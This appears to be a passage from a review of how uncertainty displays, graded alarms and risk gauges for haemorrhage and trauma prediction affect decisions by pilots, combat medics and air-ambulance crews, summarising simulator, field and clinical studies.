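Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can call for nearly opposite responses, and the wrong one can make the aircraft stall. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an early simulator test of displays to help pilots respond to icing. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 approaches with no aid, a display of the icing condition, or a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were correct, but pilots given incorrect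 information did worse than those with no aid, especially if it came as a command.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a confidence display could reduce this harm. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with advice from a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy. The other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

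Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that they were also less prone to automation bias. This is some of the best evidence for confidence displays, because the users were experts who also had to fly an aircraft, and the experiment measured a result that matters to pilots.

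However, many of the pilots told the researchers that they always rejected low-confidence advice, as Tatasciore and colleagues also report. That is a mistake when the advice is still more likely to be right than the alternative. For a medic, the most harmful version would be rejecting a correct but low-confidence diagnosis of bleeding.

The pilots could also soon see whether their response had worked, but a casualty with a slow internal bleed may look much the same ten minutes after the wrong decision.

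Later experiments with students have been less encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues asked 131 students to choose uninhabited military vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This information made no overall difference to their accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

The students did use the aid's stated confidence, though. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, took longer and found the task more demanding. That extra work is a burden for someone who is already overloaded. The paper also cites two experiments in which people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds did not help them.

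Showing the aid's reasoning helped the students more than showing its confidence. They decided faster and more accurately when the screen showed how fuel use, weather and other factors had affected the recommendation. Unlike most of the clinical explanations described earlier, this one contained much of what they needed to work out the right answer, and bleeding predictions rarely come with an explanation this complete.

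### One alarm or several

Someone with busy hands may not look at a confidence score until an alarm sounds. A graded alarm conveys some of the uncertainty itself. An ordinary alarm sounds when a measurement passes one threshold, but a graded alarm has at least two, so weaker evidence produces a warning such as "bleeding possible" and stronger evidence produces "bleeding". The level indicates how likely the event is, not how urgent it is.

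In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms on people doing a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. They concluded that graded alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental load. But *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports that the experiment had only four participants and that graded alarms did better than ordinary ones only when the workload was high.

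Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did subtractions to order chemicals while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds. They could repair the container or leave it alone, and lost as many points for repairing a good one as for ignoring a faulty one. Half could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty, but this took time away from the subtractions.

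| | Single alarm | Graded: "possibly too high" | Graded: "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 containers | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 43% | 29% | 88% |
| Acted on when checking was impossible | about 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |

When people could check, they made equally few mistakes with either system, but those with graded alarms skipped many of the checks on stronger alerts and completed more orders. This is the most promising result for medics, who could treat a casualty with a strong alert at once and examine only the doubtful cases. However, it depends on having a quick, conclusive check, and medics have few of those for internal bleeding.

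When people could not check, graded alarms again led to more completed orders and fewer wrong decisions overall. The paper concludes that graded alarms reduced both missed faults and needless repairs, but its response rates suggest that only needless repairs fell. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, and participants could not tell true warnings from false ones. On that basis, people with the single alarm would have missed about 10 faulty containers and repaired 27 good ones, while people with the graded alarm would have missed 11 or 12 and repaired 13.

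If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two systems did about equal harm, and acting on every alert would have done less than half as much. The participants had no reason to act on every alert, since both errors were penalized equally. But a medic who should act on any probability above 10% should act on a 29% warning, and the word "possible" could easily discourage them from doing so.

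*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared a single alarm with graded alarms that had two or three levels of alert. Participants made fewer wrong decisions when there were more levels, because they made fewer needless repairs. Misses did not change significantly. With three levels, participants acted on all 16 of the strongest alerts, 12 of the 18 in the middle and only one of the 34 weakest, so many of them seem to have reduced the levels to "act" and "ignore". The groups with graded alarms did no better on a second task, probably because the single-alarm group ignored so many alarms (30 of 68) that it had just as much time for that task.

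A percentage can have a similar effect on people who have only glimpsed the evidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's "confidence" that a military target was present. This "confidence" was a well-calibrated predicted probability. Targets were present in 25%, 50% and 75% of the images with those respective ratings. For sharp images, students reported a target about 34%, 52% and 77% of the time, close to the stated figures. They also raised more false alarms as the rating rose, from 26% to 63% of the images without a target.

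Spain and Bliss treat those false alarms as a drawback of showing the figure, although some increase was reasonable because targets really were more common. More troubling, when images were blurred and the rating was 50% or 75%, students who believed the aid was advanced reported more targets than those who believed it was obsolete, although both groups received the same ratings. A medic who can't see a casualty clearly might likewise be influenced by a tool's reputation.

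### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how it depends on the share of alarms that are true. Only 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when 50% of alarms were true, compared with 90% of participants when 90% were true. Many more participants ignored nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were true.

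In APPRAISE-HRI's validation study, 41% of patients at level III had haemorrhage, so an alarm at that level would be close to the reliability at which many of these participants stopped responding. Where bleeding is rarer, a smaller share of alarms would be correct. Medics may tolerate false alarms better than students working for small rewards, because they know that a missed bleed can kill. They may also tolerate them less well after months of exposure, and a two-hour experiment can't show which is the case.

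Raising the threshold can reduce misses if it makes people respond to the alarms that remain. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this in the same chemical plant, where participants could not check the alarms. A sensitive single alarm missed about one of the 30 faulty containers, and a stricter one missed about seven. But everyone with the stricter alarm acted on it every time, and they missed fewer faulty containers than people with the sensitive alarm or either of two graded alarms. The type of alarm did not affect performance on the second task.

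The stricter alarm was better only because people ignored the sensitive one. If a unit's protocol requires a full examination after every alert, and medics follow it, the sensitive alarm is safer. Zirk and colleagues add that in medicine a stricter threshold may delay an alarm rather than prevent it, because patients who are getting worse will eventually cross the threshold. How long the alarm is delayed is critical for a casualty with two or three hours to live.

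### Fear

Acute stress tends to narrow attention and make it harder to hold numbers in mind. A frightened medic might therefore notice a large red bar but miss the small "60% confident" beside it, or remember the colour and forget the number. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have put people under acute stress and measured whether they still used a confidence score to tell right advice from wrong.

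A NASA report on stress by Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015) covers the errors of airline crews in accidents. Accidents involve real fear, but each crew had a different aircraft, weather and fault, and nobody compared similar crews using different displays. In preliminary feedback on two prototype aids for choosing a diversion airport, pilots were unwilling to judge during an emergency how far to trust a system. They wanted to know beforehand that it was trustworthy, and they preferred unobtrusive hints about relevant data to a ranked list of airports.

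Medics might feel the same way, but their wish would be hard to grant because no haemorrhage algorithm is accurate enough to trust in every case. Somebody has to decide when to doubt it. Part of that decision could be written into a protocol in advance, for example by requiring a second examination whenever the tool reports a weak signal. The medic would then need to recognise one message and remember one action, instead of weighing a percentage under fire.

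### Colours in the dark

About one man in twelve has some form of red-green colour-vision deficiency, which can make red, amber and green hard to tell apart on a display. The participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment had all reported normal colour vision, and each colour came with a written message. The results therefore don't show how well colour would work alone, or for someone who confuses red with green.

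Nobody sees colour well in very dim light, because the cells in the eye that work in the dark don't distinguish colours. Most night-vision goggles show everything in shades of one colour, so a green bar and an amber bar may differ only in brightness. Goggles focused on the distance also blur a tablet held in the hand. Brightening the screen can dazzle the wearer or reveal the medic's position. A red torch is less visible from far away, but it makes red ink on a white casualty card almost invisible.

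Designers can avoid most of these problems by never using colour alone. Numerals, bar lengths and distinct shapes remain readable in one colour, and APPRAISE-HRI already labels its three levels with Roman numerals. The display should also use one of these cues for confidence, because a medic in goggles could mistake a paler bar or a blurred edge for poor focus.

### Sound and vibration

A clinician who is looking at a wound instead of a screen can still hear an alert. Wiczorek and Manzey used only visual alerts because earlier experiments had suggested that using sight or sound made little difference when comparing graded with single alarms. Those experiments took place indoors. In a helicopter, the engine can drown out a tone, and on the ground a tone can reveal a patrol's position. An earpiece solves the second problem, but its tones compete with the radio.

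Vibration is silent and works in the dark. In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, Cun, Fan and colleagues argue for adding touch to sight and sound because long monitoring and emergencies can overload the eyes and ears. But a medic who is running, kneeling on rubble or riding in a vehicle may not feel a wristband buzz.

Both signals can also convey only a little about uncertainty. If a simple graded alarm used a strong buzz for "bleeding" and a weak one for "bleeding possible", the medic could take the weak buzz to mean a less serious injury, or miss it. One distinct signal that means "look at the screen" would be safer, with the probability and any doubt about it shown there.

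## Studies with medics and paramedics

Most display research with medics concerns the compensatory reserve measurement (CRM) "fuel gauge". The gauge shows a severity index but no confidence score, so amber looks the same whether the algorithm's estimate is good or bad. In two experiments, medics and paramedics recognised a bleeding patient nearly eight minutes sooner when they had such an index. The benefit of recognising bleeding sooner depends on what the colours mean and how often they are wrong.

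### Where the colours change

The bands described earlier, with borders at 75 and 40, are one of several versions. In *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement*, Ortiz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe an Army field exercise in which the gauge stopped showing green at 70. Convertino, Wampler and colleagues (2020) studied trauma patients and arrived at lower borders in *Validating clinical threshold values for a dashboard view*.

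| Version | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army gauge described by Li | 75 to 100 | 40 to 75 | below 40 |
| 2024 field exercise | above 70 | 40 to 69 | below 40 |
| Best fit to trauma patients | 60 or more | 30 to 59 | below 30 |

A score of 35 would appear red on the first two gauges and amber on the third. Li does not explain why the Army chose 75 and 40.

The lower borders are at least based on patient data. Convertino and colleagues recorded the scores of 285 injured people on arrival at a trauma centre, 32 of whom had haemorrhage, and looked for the borders that predicted it best. Compared with green patients, the odds of haemorrhage were 6.5 times as high for amber patients (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.9) and 12.2 times as high for red ones (3.8 to 38.9). Grouping the scores into three colours lost little accuracy, as the full score ranked a patient with haemorrhage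 above one without it 79% of the time and the colours did so 77% of the time. But the researchers chose the borders and measured their performance on the same patients, which usually makes the results look better than they would be on new ones. With only 32 haemorrhages, they also couldn't establish that the odds were higher for red patients than for amber ones.

A medic can't work out how likely bleeding is from odds ratios alone, because that also depends on how many patients fall into each band. In *Compensatory reserve detects subclinical shock with more expeditious prediction*, 56 of 205 trauma patients (27%) scored below 60. If a similar share scored below 60 in the earlier study, a rough estimate is that 5% of green patients, 25% of amber patients and just under 40% of red patients had haemorrhage.

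On those figures, a medic who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on amber as well as red. Medics who also used APPRAISE-HRI would have to remember that its middle level slightly lowers the estimate, whereas amber raises it.

A green reading isn't a guarantee either. The study of 205 patients also measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Its counts imply that 63 of the 149 patients with a normal systolic pressure and a CRM score of at least 60 had raised lactate. Lactate can rise for other reasons, so these patients weren't necessarily bleeding. But a medic who saw only the gauge would have had no reason to look further.

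Higher borders catch more of these patients but also raise more false alarms. With the border at 70, one of Ortiz's 20 healthy volunteers was already in amber before the experiment began, and with it at 75, four seem to have been. A soldier who is amber when uninjured will still be amber after a minor wound, and a medic who doesn't know the soldier's usual score could mistake that for a sign of blood loss.

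It is also unclear whether the trauma results apply to the current algorithm. *Wearable Sensors Incorporating Compensatory Reserve Measurement for Advancing Physiological Monitoring* (Convertino, Schauer and colleagues, 2020), a review from the same year, used the name CRM for the algorithm in an FDA-cleared finger device. Bedolla and colleagues call that algorithm the Compensatory Reserve Index and reserve "CRM" for the newer neural network, which has no clearance. If the trauma study used the cleared device, its borders apply to the older algorithm. The two algorithms can differ by 20 points on a single reading, enough to move a casualty from the middle of amber into red.

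### How often the gauge shows the right colour

Ortiz and colleagues ran the newer algorithm live on their volunteers while a suction chamber simulated blood loss. They compared the colour on the screen with the correct colour for each volunteer's true reserve.

| True zone | Share of the time the gauge showed it (median) |
|---|---|
| Green | 83% |
| Amber | 87% |
| Red | 60% |

When the gauge should have shown red but didn't, it usually showed amber. Only about 1% of readings from the other two zones came up red. A medic can therefore take a red reading very seriously, but amber offers little reassurance. If a casualty is equally likely to be in any of the three zones, these figures imply that more than a quarter of amber readings come from people who should be in red.

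On average, amber appeared about 18 minutes before the end of the experiment and red less than seven minutes before. Watching for a marked trend in heart rate gave about six and a half minutes' warning, so a medic who waited for red would have gained almost nothing over one who tracked heart rate carefully. The gauge's benefit comes from acting on amber or on a falling score.

The number of minutes depends on the experiment's timetable, in which the suction increased every five minutes. A casualty with a torn artery could go from green to red much faster.

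Even these results may overstate the algorithm's performance. Bedolla and colleagues, whose comparison used the same kind of experiment, acknowledge that some of their 20 volunteers could have been among the 194 people whose data trained the algorithm. All the volunteers were also healthy and lying still.

### A low score without blood loss

*Bridging the gap between military prolonged field care monitoring and exploration spaceflight* (Schlotman, Lehnhardt and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 men went through simulated blood loss twice, once at normal body temperature and once at 38.2°C. Before the suction used to simulate blood loss began, their average score was 92% at normal temperature and 43% when they were hot, which is three points from red on the Army's gauge. The pale man from the explosion could therefore have a low score from heat alone if he had spent the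 afternoon in body armour in the sun.

The low score was correct in one sense, because the overheated men did have less in reserve. Heat widens the blood vessels in the skin, which leaves less blood for the rest of the body, and the men collapsed at a suction of 60 mmHg instead of 100. But they hadn't lost any blood, so a medic who read 43 as a sign of internal bleeding would have been wrong. The casualty might need shade and water, and someone else should get the seat on the helicopter.

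The same score can also correspond to very different amounts of blood loss. When researchers drew blood from two healthy volunteers, one used up about 70% of his reserve after losing roughly 1,200 ml, while the other used up only about 30% after losing 1,400 ml. Because the gauge reflects how well each person is coping, it helps a medic judge who will collapse first, but it is less useful for deciding how much blood to give or whether a patient is bleeding at all.

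A confidence score for the gauge would not show any of this uncertainty. An algorithm could correctly estimate the hot soldier's reserve at 43% with high confidence, but the medic would still have to determine the cause with a thermometer and an examination.

### Recognising a bleeding patient sooner

*Promoting early diagnosis of hemodynamic instability during simulated hemorrhage* (Muniz, Wampler and colleagues, 2013) reports the first of the two display tests. The researchers asked 50 paramedics from a large city fire department to watch a monitor and press a key when they believed the patient had become unstable. Each paramedic did this once with standard vital signs and once with the Compensatory Reserve Index added. They took an average of 18.3 minutes with vital signs alone and 10.7 minutes with the index.

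If all the paramedics saw the vital signs first, practice could account for some of that difference. The second test, *Combat medic testing of a novel monitoring capability for early detection of hemorrhage* (2020), avoids this problem because it randomly assigned 77 Army combat medics to one of three conditions: a stable patient, a bleeding patient with standard vital signs, or the same bleeding patient with CRM as well. Medics with CRM took 11.0 minutes to recognise that the patient was unstable, compared with 18.9 minutes for those with standard vital signs alone. This gain of 7.9 minutes is almost the same as the paramedics' 7.6, so practice probably explains little of theirs.

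Saving eight minutes could matter a great deal. Bedolla and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute of delay in detecting haemorrhage raises deaths within 30 days by 1.5%. The time saved helps only if the medic can use it, for example to give blood or call the helicopter earlier.

However, time to recognition does not account for false alarms. Someone who pressed the key as soon as the screen lit up would get the best possible score on a bleeding patient. Only tests with stable patients can measure false alarms, and the paramedic study's abstract mentions no such patients. The medic study had one stable group, so it could measure how often medics raised false alarms, but it would have needed a fourth group to compare false alarms with and without CRM.

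The design of the index and the scenario also partly determined the result. Developers trained the index to fall steadily while blood pressure holds up, and the patient on the screen was bleeding in the way the index was designed to track, so anyone who understood and believed the gauge would respond earlier. The tests do show that medics and paramedics understand such a gauge and are willing to act on it, which matters because many of the clinicians in earlier sections largely ignored good advice.

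In the published summaries of both tests, the index is never wrong, so neither test can show whether medics know when to distrust it. The eight-minute gain could come from medics who weighed the index against everything else on the monitor, or from medics who watched only its coloured bar. The two groups would behave differently only when the index was wrong, for example because the sensor had slipped.

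A test that could tell them apart would need at least four kinds of casualty:

| | Gauge is right | Gauge is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Bleeding** | Score falls as he bleeds | Score stays high because the signal is poor |
| **Not bleeding** | Score stays high | Score is 43 because he is overheated |

Half of the medics would see the gauge and half would not, and the researchers would count misses and false alarms separately in each cell. The main obstacle is time, because 20-minute recordings of each casualty would limit each medic to a handful of cases. The pharmacists' results were so hard to interpret because there were only a handful of wrong readings per person. Short clips, each followed by a decision to send, treat or wait, would allow many more cases. They would also be closer to triage, where the medic arrives when events are already under way.

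### The gauge in a field exercise

More than 90 soldiers, including some with no medical role, also tried the gauge outdoors at the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment in 2024, using a tablet that showed it beside ordinary vital signs. Ortiz and colleagues report that the soldiers correctly identified deterioration in 93% of simulated casualties. Participants then used the gauge in their triage and evacuation decisions during a mass-casualty scenario set in a town.

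This is the most realistic evidence so far that people can read the display in the field. However, the 93% is hard to interpret because Ortiz's account gives no figure for soldiers without the gauge, or for how often soldiers wrongly thought stable casualties were getting worse. The success of non-medical soldiers is also encouraging, since a casualty's nearest helper is often another rifleman, but people without medical training have the least knowledge to challenge a wrong reading.

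The current app can monitor only one patient, which also limits its use in mass-casualty events. A medic with three patients would need three devices, or would have to move one sensor from patient to patient and lose the trend each time. Ortiz and colleagues plan a version for several patients. They also point out that a low but steady score is less urgent than the same score when it is falling.

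Simulated casualties don't have cold, bloody or shaking hands. In their sensor review, Convertino and colleagues acknowledged that the cleared finger device had given clinicians only limited information about patients because it moved and slipped. They expected movement to disturb the signal from any conscious casualty, since even talking or coughing can do so. Among other remedies, they proposed scoring the quality of every heartbeat's waveform and discarding the bad ones before calculating CRM. But the displays they discussed were a single number or a red, yellow or green light, with no indication of how much of the signal had been kept.

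A field trial of a different tool shows why the medic needs that sign. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* reports measurements from 13 soldiers wearing sensors. The system could not determine whether a breathing rate of zero meant that the soldier was dead or that the sensor was damaged or disconnected. A medic beside the soldier would know at once, but one watching a dozen soldiers on a tablet from behind a wall might assume a living casualty was dead, or run through gunfire to reach a soldier whose sensor had only come loose.

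Li reports that the Army Medical Department has nonetheless mandated the inclusion of CRM in a wearable trauma sensor now under development. *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the technology remains investigational, with little independent validation and no clinical trials that measured patient outcomes. One of the review's authors invented a competing index and so has an interest in the question. CRM's developers have an interest too, and one of them, Victor Convertino, is an author of most of the studies described here.

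### 4TDS: three outputs on one phone

CRM began in a physiology laboratory, and its display was added later. Nemeth and colleagues started work on 4TDS, the prototype phone system that includes the haemorrhage algorithm, by interviewing its intended users. They spoke to 17 medics from the Army, Navy and Air Force, who on average had served for 17 years and deployed four times. Each session lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and the medics commented on rough drafts of the screens.

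In the interviews, medics said that 30 minutes' warning of shock would be more than enough, although the team had built its model to give up to 90. The model is less accurate the further ahead it predicts. It ranked a patient with shock above one without it 83% of the time at onset and 78% of the time 90 minutes ahead. Designers can therefore use a later, somewhat more reliable prediction and still give medics enough warning.

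The finished prototype showed the probability that the casualty needs a massive transfusion, alongside the haemorrhage risk level and the probability of shock. These three estimates measure different things, in two formats, and can appear to conflict. A casualty might have a low haemorrhage risk and a 40% probability of shock, which could mean that something other than bleeding is wrong or that one of the models is mistaken. The shock model was also trained on intensive-care patients at the Mayo Clinic, whereas the haemorrhage model was trained on trauma patients. Nemeth and colleagues do not report what medics did when the estimates appeared to conflict.

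In the November 2021 assessment, 47 medics put the sensor on themselves, looked at their own vital signs on the phone and then assessed two simulated casualties. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, they gave 6.2 to the statement that the haemorrhage display fitted their normal practice. Their lowest ratings, between 5.0 and 5.5, were for statements that the new system was better than the tools they already had.

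Everyone assessed both casualties correctly and no group worked without the display, so the exercise could not show whether the display improved performance. The assessment was meant to test usability, and it is good evidence that medics of varying experience found the screens usable.

### OSISP: showing what is missing

*Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage* (Bakidou, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish project that redesigned the page presenting predictions from On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) to show more of the uncertainty. The model estimates the risk that an injured adult is severely hurt, so that an ambulance crew can choose between the nearest hospital and a more distant trauma centre.

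The research began with a seven-hour workshop for eight people, including ambulance staff, emergency doctors, a trauma surgeon and two industry representatives. The group mapped an ambulance call from the first alert to the handover, using two example cases: a pedestrian hit by a car and an elderly person who had fallen at home. Participants thought that a prediction would be most useful in cases like the fall. The crew knows what to do for a patient with obvious severe injuries, but an elderly person who has fallen may be fine or may be bleeding inside the skull.

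A model is also most likely to give a middling probability for borderline patients, so it offers the least help in the cases where crews most want it. A middling figure can still be informative if the page shows the reason for it. The new OSISP page therefore lists the measurements entered and those still missing, and can filter each list to the top three. A crew that sees a risk of 30% with blood pressure missing knows that the figure is provisional and can usually take the reading in under a minute. The list cannot show whether a measurement was entered incorrectly or is otherwise wrong.

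The page also has an exploration mode, in which users can change the inputs and see how the prediction changes. A crew unsure whether a pulse was 95 or 115 could try both values and recount only if the predicted risk changes substantially. However, users may mistake the model for a simulation of the patient. Lowering the heart rate on the screen shows how the model would classify a different person with a slower pulse, not what would happen if the crew slowed this patient's heart. Users may also be tempted to adjust a doubtful reading until the advice matches what they already wanted to do.

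Fear of blame could add to that temptation. Workshop participants said that colleagues who worried about punishment for a wrong decision did assessments and treatments that patients didn't need. A stored prediction of high risk might make such a crew even less willing to choose the nearer hospital. The American trauma physicians had a similar worry about overruling a recorded recommendation.

The design is still a proposal. Bakidou and colleagues drew the page in PowerPoint, and three of the eight workshop participants co-wrote the paper. Six users had rated an earlier prototype highly, but the team says that usability testing must come next. Nobody yet knows whether a crew in a moving ambulance would look at the list of missing measurements, let alone open the exploration mode.

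### Willingness to delegate

All these tools leave the decision to the medic. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is studying when people would hand difficult decisions to an algorithm, in a programme called In the Moment. In British trials in October 2025, medics judged whether they would delegate to a decision-maker without being told that it was an AI.

Some medics distrust anything that comes from a computer and others are too impressed by it. Hiding the label in a blind comparison removes both reactions, so medics judge the decisions themselves. This suits triage, where experienced people can disagree about whom to treat first without either having made an error.

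Delegation is a judgement about a decision-maker as a whole, which makes it closer to trust than to reliance on one output about one casualty. Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 casualties in 100 and a medic working alone is right about 80. Delegating would be sensible, but the medic would then follow all ten wrong outputs. A medic who kept the decision, accepted the 90 right outputs and corrected four of the ten wrong ones would be right about 94. A confidence display is supposed to help medics catch such errors, and a vote on whether to delegate doesn't measure whether they can.

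The blind design also withholds information that matters in the field. A medic holding a tablet knows that the advice comes from a machine and knows some of that machine's relevant limits, such as that it cannot detect blood soaking through the back of a jacket.

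## Studies of prediction scores in hospital and air-ambulance use

Studies of tools in everyday use can measure deaths and late treatments among real patients, but they test the display together with everything introduced alongside it. For example, before switching on a sepsis alert in December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego surveyed nurses, ran teaching sessions, redesigned the alert and had physicians check its output in the background (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). Researchers could attribute a fall in deaths to the display only by running the same algorithm with two different displays, and none of the studies below did that.

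### A risk scale for air-ambulance crews

The study closest to a medic's situation took place in southern England in the first half of 2019. *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) compares 51 doctors and paramedics from two air-ambulance services with a model that predicts trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of clotting after injury. The model is a Bayesian network, which calculates risk from linked probabilities. The crews made 184 assessments of 135 patients. Of those patients, 26 (19%) developed the condition. Half of those 26 died, compared with one of the other 109.

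For *The Impact of a Bayesian Network for Pre-Hospital Decision-Support after Trauma* (Marsden, 2020), researchers kept the model's output from crews during treatment, as the British medicines regulator had advised. Back at base, crew members recalled how likely they had thought the condition was after first examining the patient and again at handover. A researcher then showed them the model's output and asked for a new estimate.

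The output appeared on a scale with five colours:

| Colour | Label | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dark green | Very low | below 2% |
| Light green | Low | 2% to 4% |
| Yellow-green | Medium | 4% to 12% |
| Orange | High | 12% to 33% |
| Red | Very high | above 33% |

The width of each band matched the share of earlier trauma patients who fell into it, so dark green took up 60% of the scale and red only the last 10%. This helps a crew see how unusual a patient is, but the labels can mislead, because a patient with a 35% probability is in the red band although about two in three such patients would clot normally.

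The table shows how good the estimates were. Discrimination is the chance of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it. The Brier skill score measures how accurate the percentages are, with 1 being perfect and 0 being no better than giving every patient the average risk. The last column converts the thesis's calibration figures into an example, assuming no other calibration error.

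| | Discrimination | Brier skill score | Actual risk when the estimate was 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews, after first examination | 0.83 | 0.00 | 17% |
| Crews, at handover | 0.87 | 0.18 | 21% |
| Crews, after seeing the model's output | 0.88 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Model, using the first examination | 0.87 | 0.34 | 49% |

The model did not rank patients significantly better than the crews did after their first examination (p = 0.33), but it was better calibrated. The crews ranked patients well but overestimated the risk so much that their percentages were no more accurate than assigning every patient a risk of 19%.

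The crews' predictions had improved without the system's help by handover, typically about an hour after they reached the patient. The display added at most the difference between the second and third rows, which is small. Even that difference may not be due to the display, because no group made a third estimate without seeing the output. Marsden and colleagues conclude that the system "may augment" clinicians' predictions, and these figures don't support a much stronger claim.

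The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because it used only what the crew knew after the first examination, while the crew had since watched how the patient responded to treatment. A medic who looks at a tablet in the first minutes wouldn't have that extra information, so the display might help more then. The study couldn't test this because nobody saw the output that early.

Crews also rated how hard each prediction was. The median difficulty rating fell from 2.5 to 2.0 out of 10 after they saw the output, a small but statistically significant change. Easier decisions could leave crews more attention for the patient. But their ability to rank patients had hardly changed, and a display that only reassured them would produce the same ratings.

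### When the model's forecast was too low

The researchers also converted the model's probability into a forecast of how many units of blood the patient would receive within four hours of injury (none, one to four, or more than four). These forecasts were often too low, so the data are a rare record of how clinicians revise their estimates for real patients when the advice is poor. The counts below come from Marsden's tables and cover 133 patients, 60 of whom received blood.

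| | Crews before seeing the output | Crews after seeing it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 88 | 92 | 89 |
| No blood forecast, but the patient received some | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Blood forecast, but the patient received none | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Forecast of more than four units correct (28 patients) | 15 | 15 | 4 |

After the crews saw the output, their numbers of false alarms and misses both moved closer to the model's. They wrongly predicted that a patient would receive blood eight fewer times, but missed two more patients who did receive it. Accuracy rose from 66% to 69%. However, if a miss counts as nine points of harm and a false alarm as one, the revised forecasts were slightly worse than the originals (60 points against 50). That difference depends on two patients and could easily be chance.

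The last row is more encouraging. The model recognised only four of the 28 patients who needed the most blood, yet the crews still identified 15 of them after seeing its forecasts. However, the crews had given blood to 38 of the study's patients on the way to hospital, so they knew that a forecast of "none" was wrong for those patients. A medic who is still deciding whether to give blood doesn't have that information to check the forecast against.

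Marsden suspects that the forecasts were low because the training data came from patients treated between 2008 and 2013, and doctors have since become more willing to transfuse. The inputs can also be wrong. In a separate check of 177 patients, crews recognised 77% of chest injuries before reaching hospital, 48% of abdominal injuries and 35% of pelvic injuries. The model takes suspected injuries as inputs, so a missed pelvic fracture can lower its estimate. A list of missing measurements would not reveal this mistake, because the crew has entered an answer.

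The thesis also summarises two earlier tests of the hospital version of the model, which had a similar pattern. In one, 32 clinicians judged ten written cases. In the other, trauma team leaders judged 61 real patients and saw the output only after the patient had left their care. In both tests, the output lowered clinicians' estimates for patients whose clotting was normal. In the test with real patients, it did not change the already high estimates for those with the condition. In the written test, junior staff were more likely than senior staff to trust the model.

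The display therefore seems mainly to make people worry less, which saves blood when the model is right. But if it also reassures a medic about a patient whose risk the model has underestimated, the patient could die. Medics probably resemble the junior staff more than the senior staff.

In 2025, British researchers were still preparing for a trial with live advice. A registry entry, ISRCTN's *Digital trauma handover* (2025), describes a study at London's Air Ambulance, one of the two services in the 2019 study. The researchers aimed to collect 0–100% risk estimates from about 60 clinicians across 300 call-outs and compare them with patients' outcomes. The results are meant to inform a future AI tool, but the clinicians received no AI predictions during the study.

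### Entering the data without seeing the answer

A French pilot study in 2022 did not show clinicians the algorithm's output. *Pilot deployment of a machine-learning enhanced prediction of need for hemorrhage resuscitation* describes ShockMatrix, a phone app for the doctor who leads a hospital's trauma team. In France, ambulance services typically call the hospital about half an hour before the patient arrives. During that call, the leader entered nine facts, including the lowest blood pressure, the highest heart rate and a finger-prick haemoglobin reading. The leader then predicted whether the patient would need treatment for major bleeding and recorded how confident they were in the prediction and in the information from the ambulance.

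The model had learned from 28,614 patients in a French trauma registry. It counted a patient as high risk at a probability of 11% or more, because the developers wanted few misses. Of the 139 patients in the pilot, 22 needed treatment for bleeding. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Model | Trauma leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding patients missed | 11 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| False alarms | 17 of 117 | 24 of 117 |
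| Likelihood ratio of "will need treatment" | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of "won't need treatment" | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The paper calls the two comparable, which is fair given how few patients were bleeding. But the model missed half of the bleeding patients despite its low threshold. Its score on a measure that mainly penalises misses fell from 0.76 in the registry to 0.49 in the pilot. A "low risk" result would have given a leader little reassurance, since a likelihood ratio of 0.59 lowers a 16% probability of bleeding only to about 10%.

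The pilot showed that busy doctors can enter the data in less than two minutes, and they reported 87% satisfaction with the app. However, only 23 of the 54 doctors invited took part, and they recorded fewer than half of the eligible patients. A doctor can spare two minutes when the patient is half an hour away, but a medic with three casualties would spend up to six minutes typing.

### "Indeterminate" sepsis predictions

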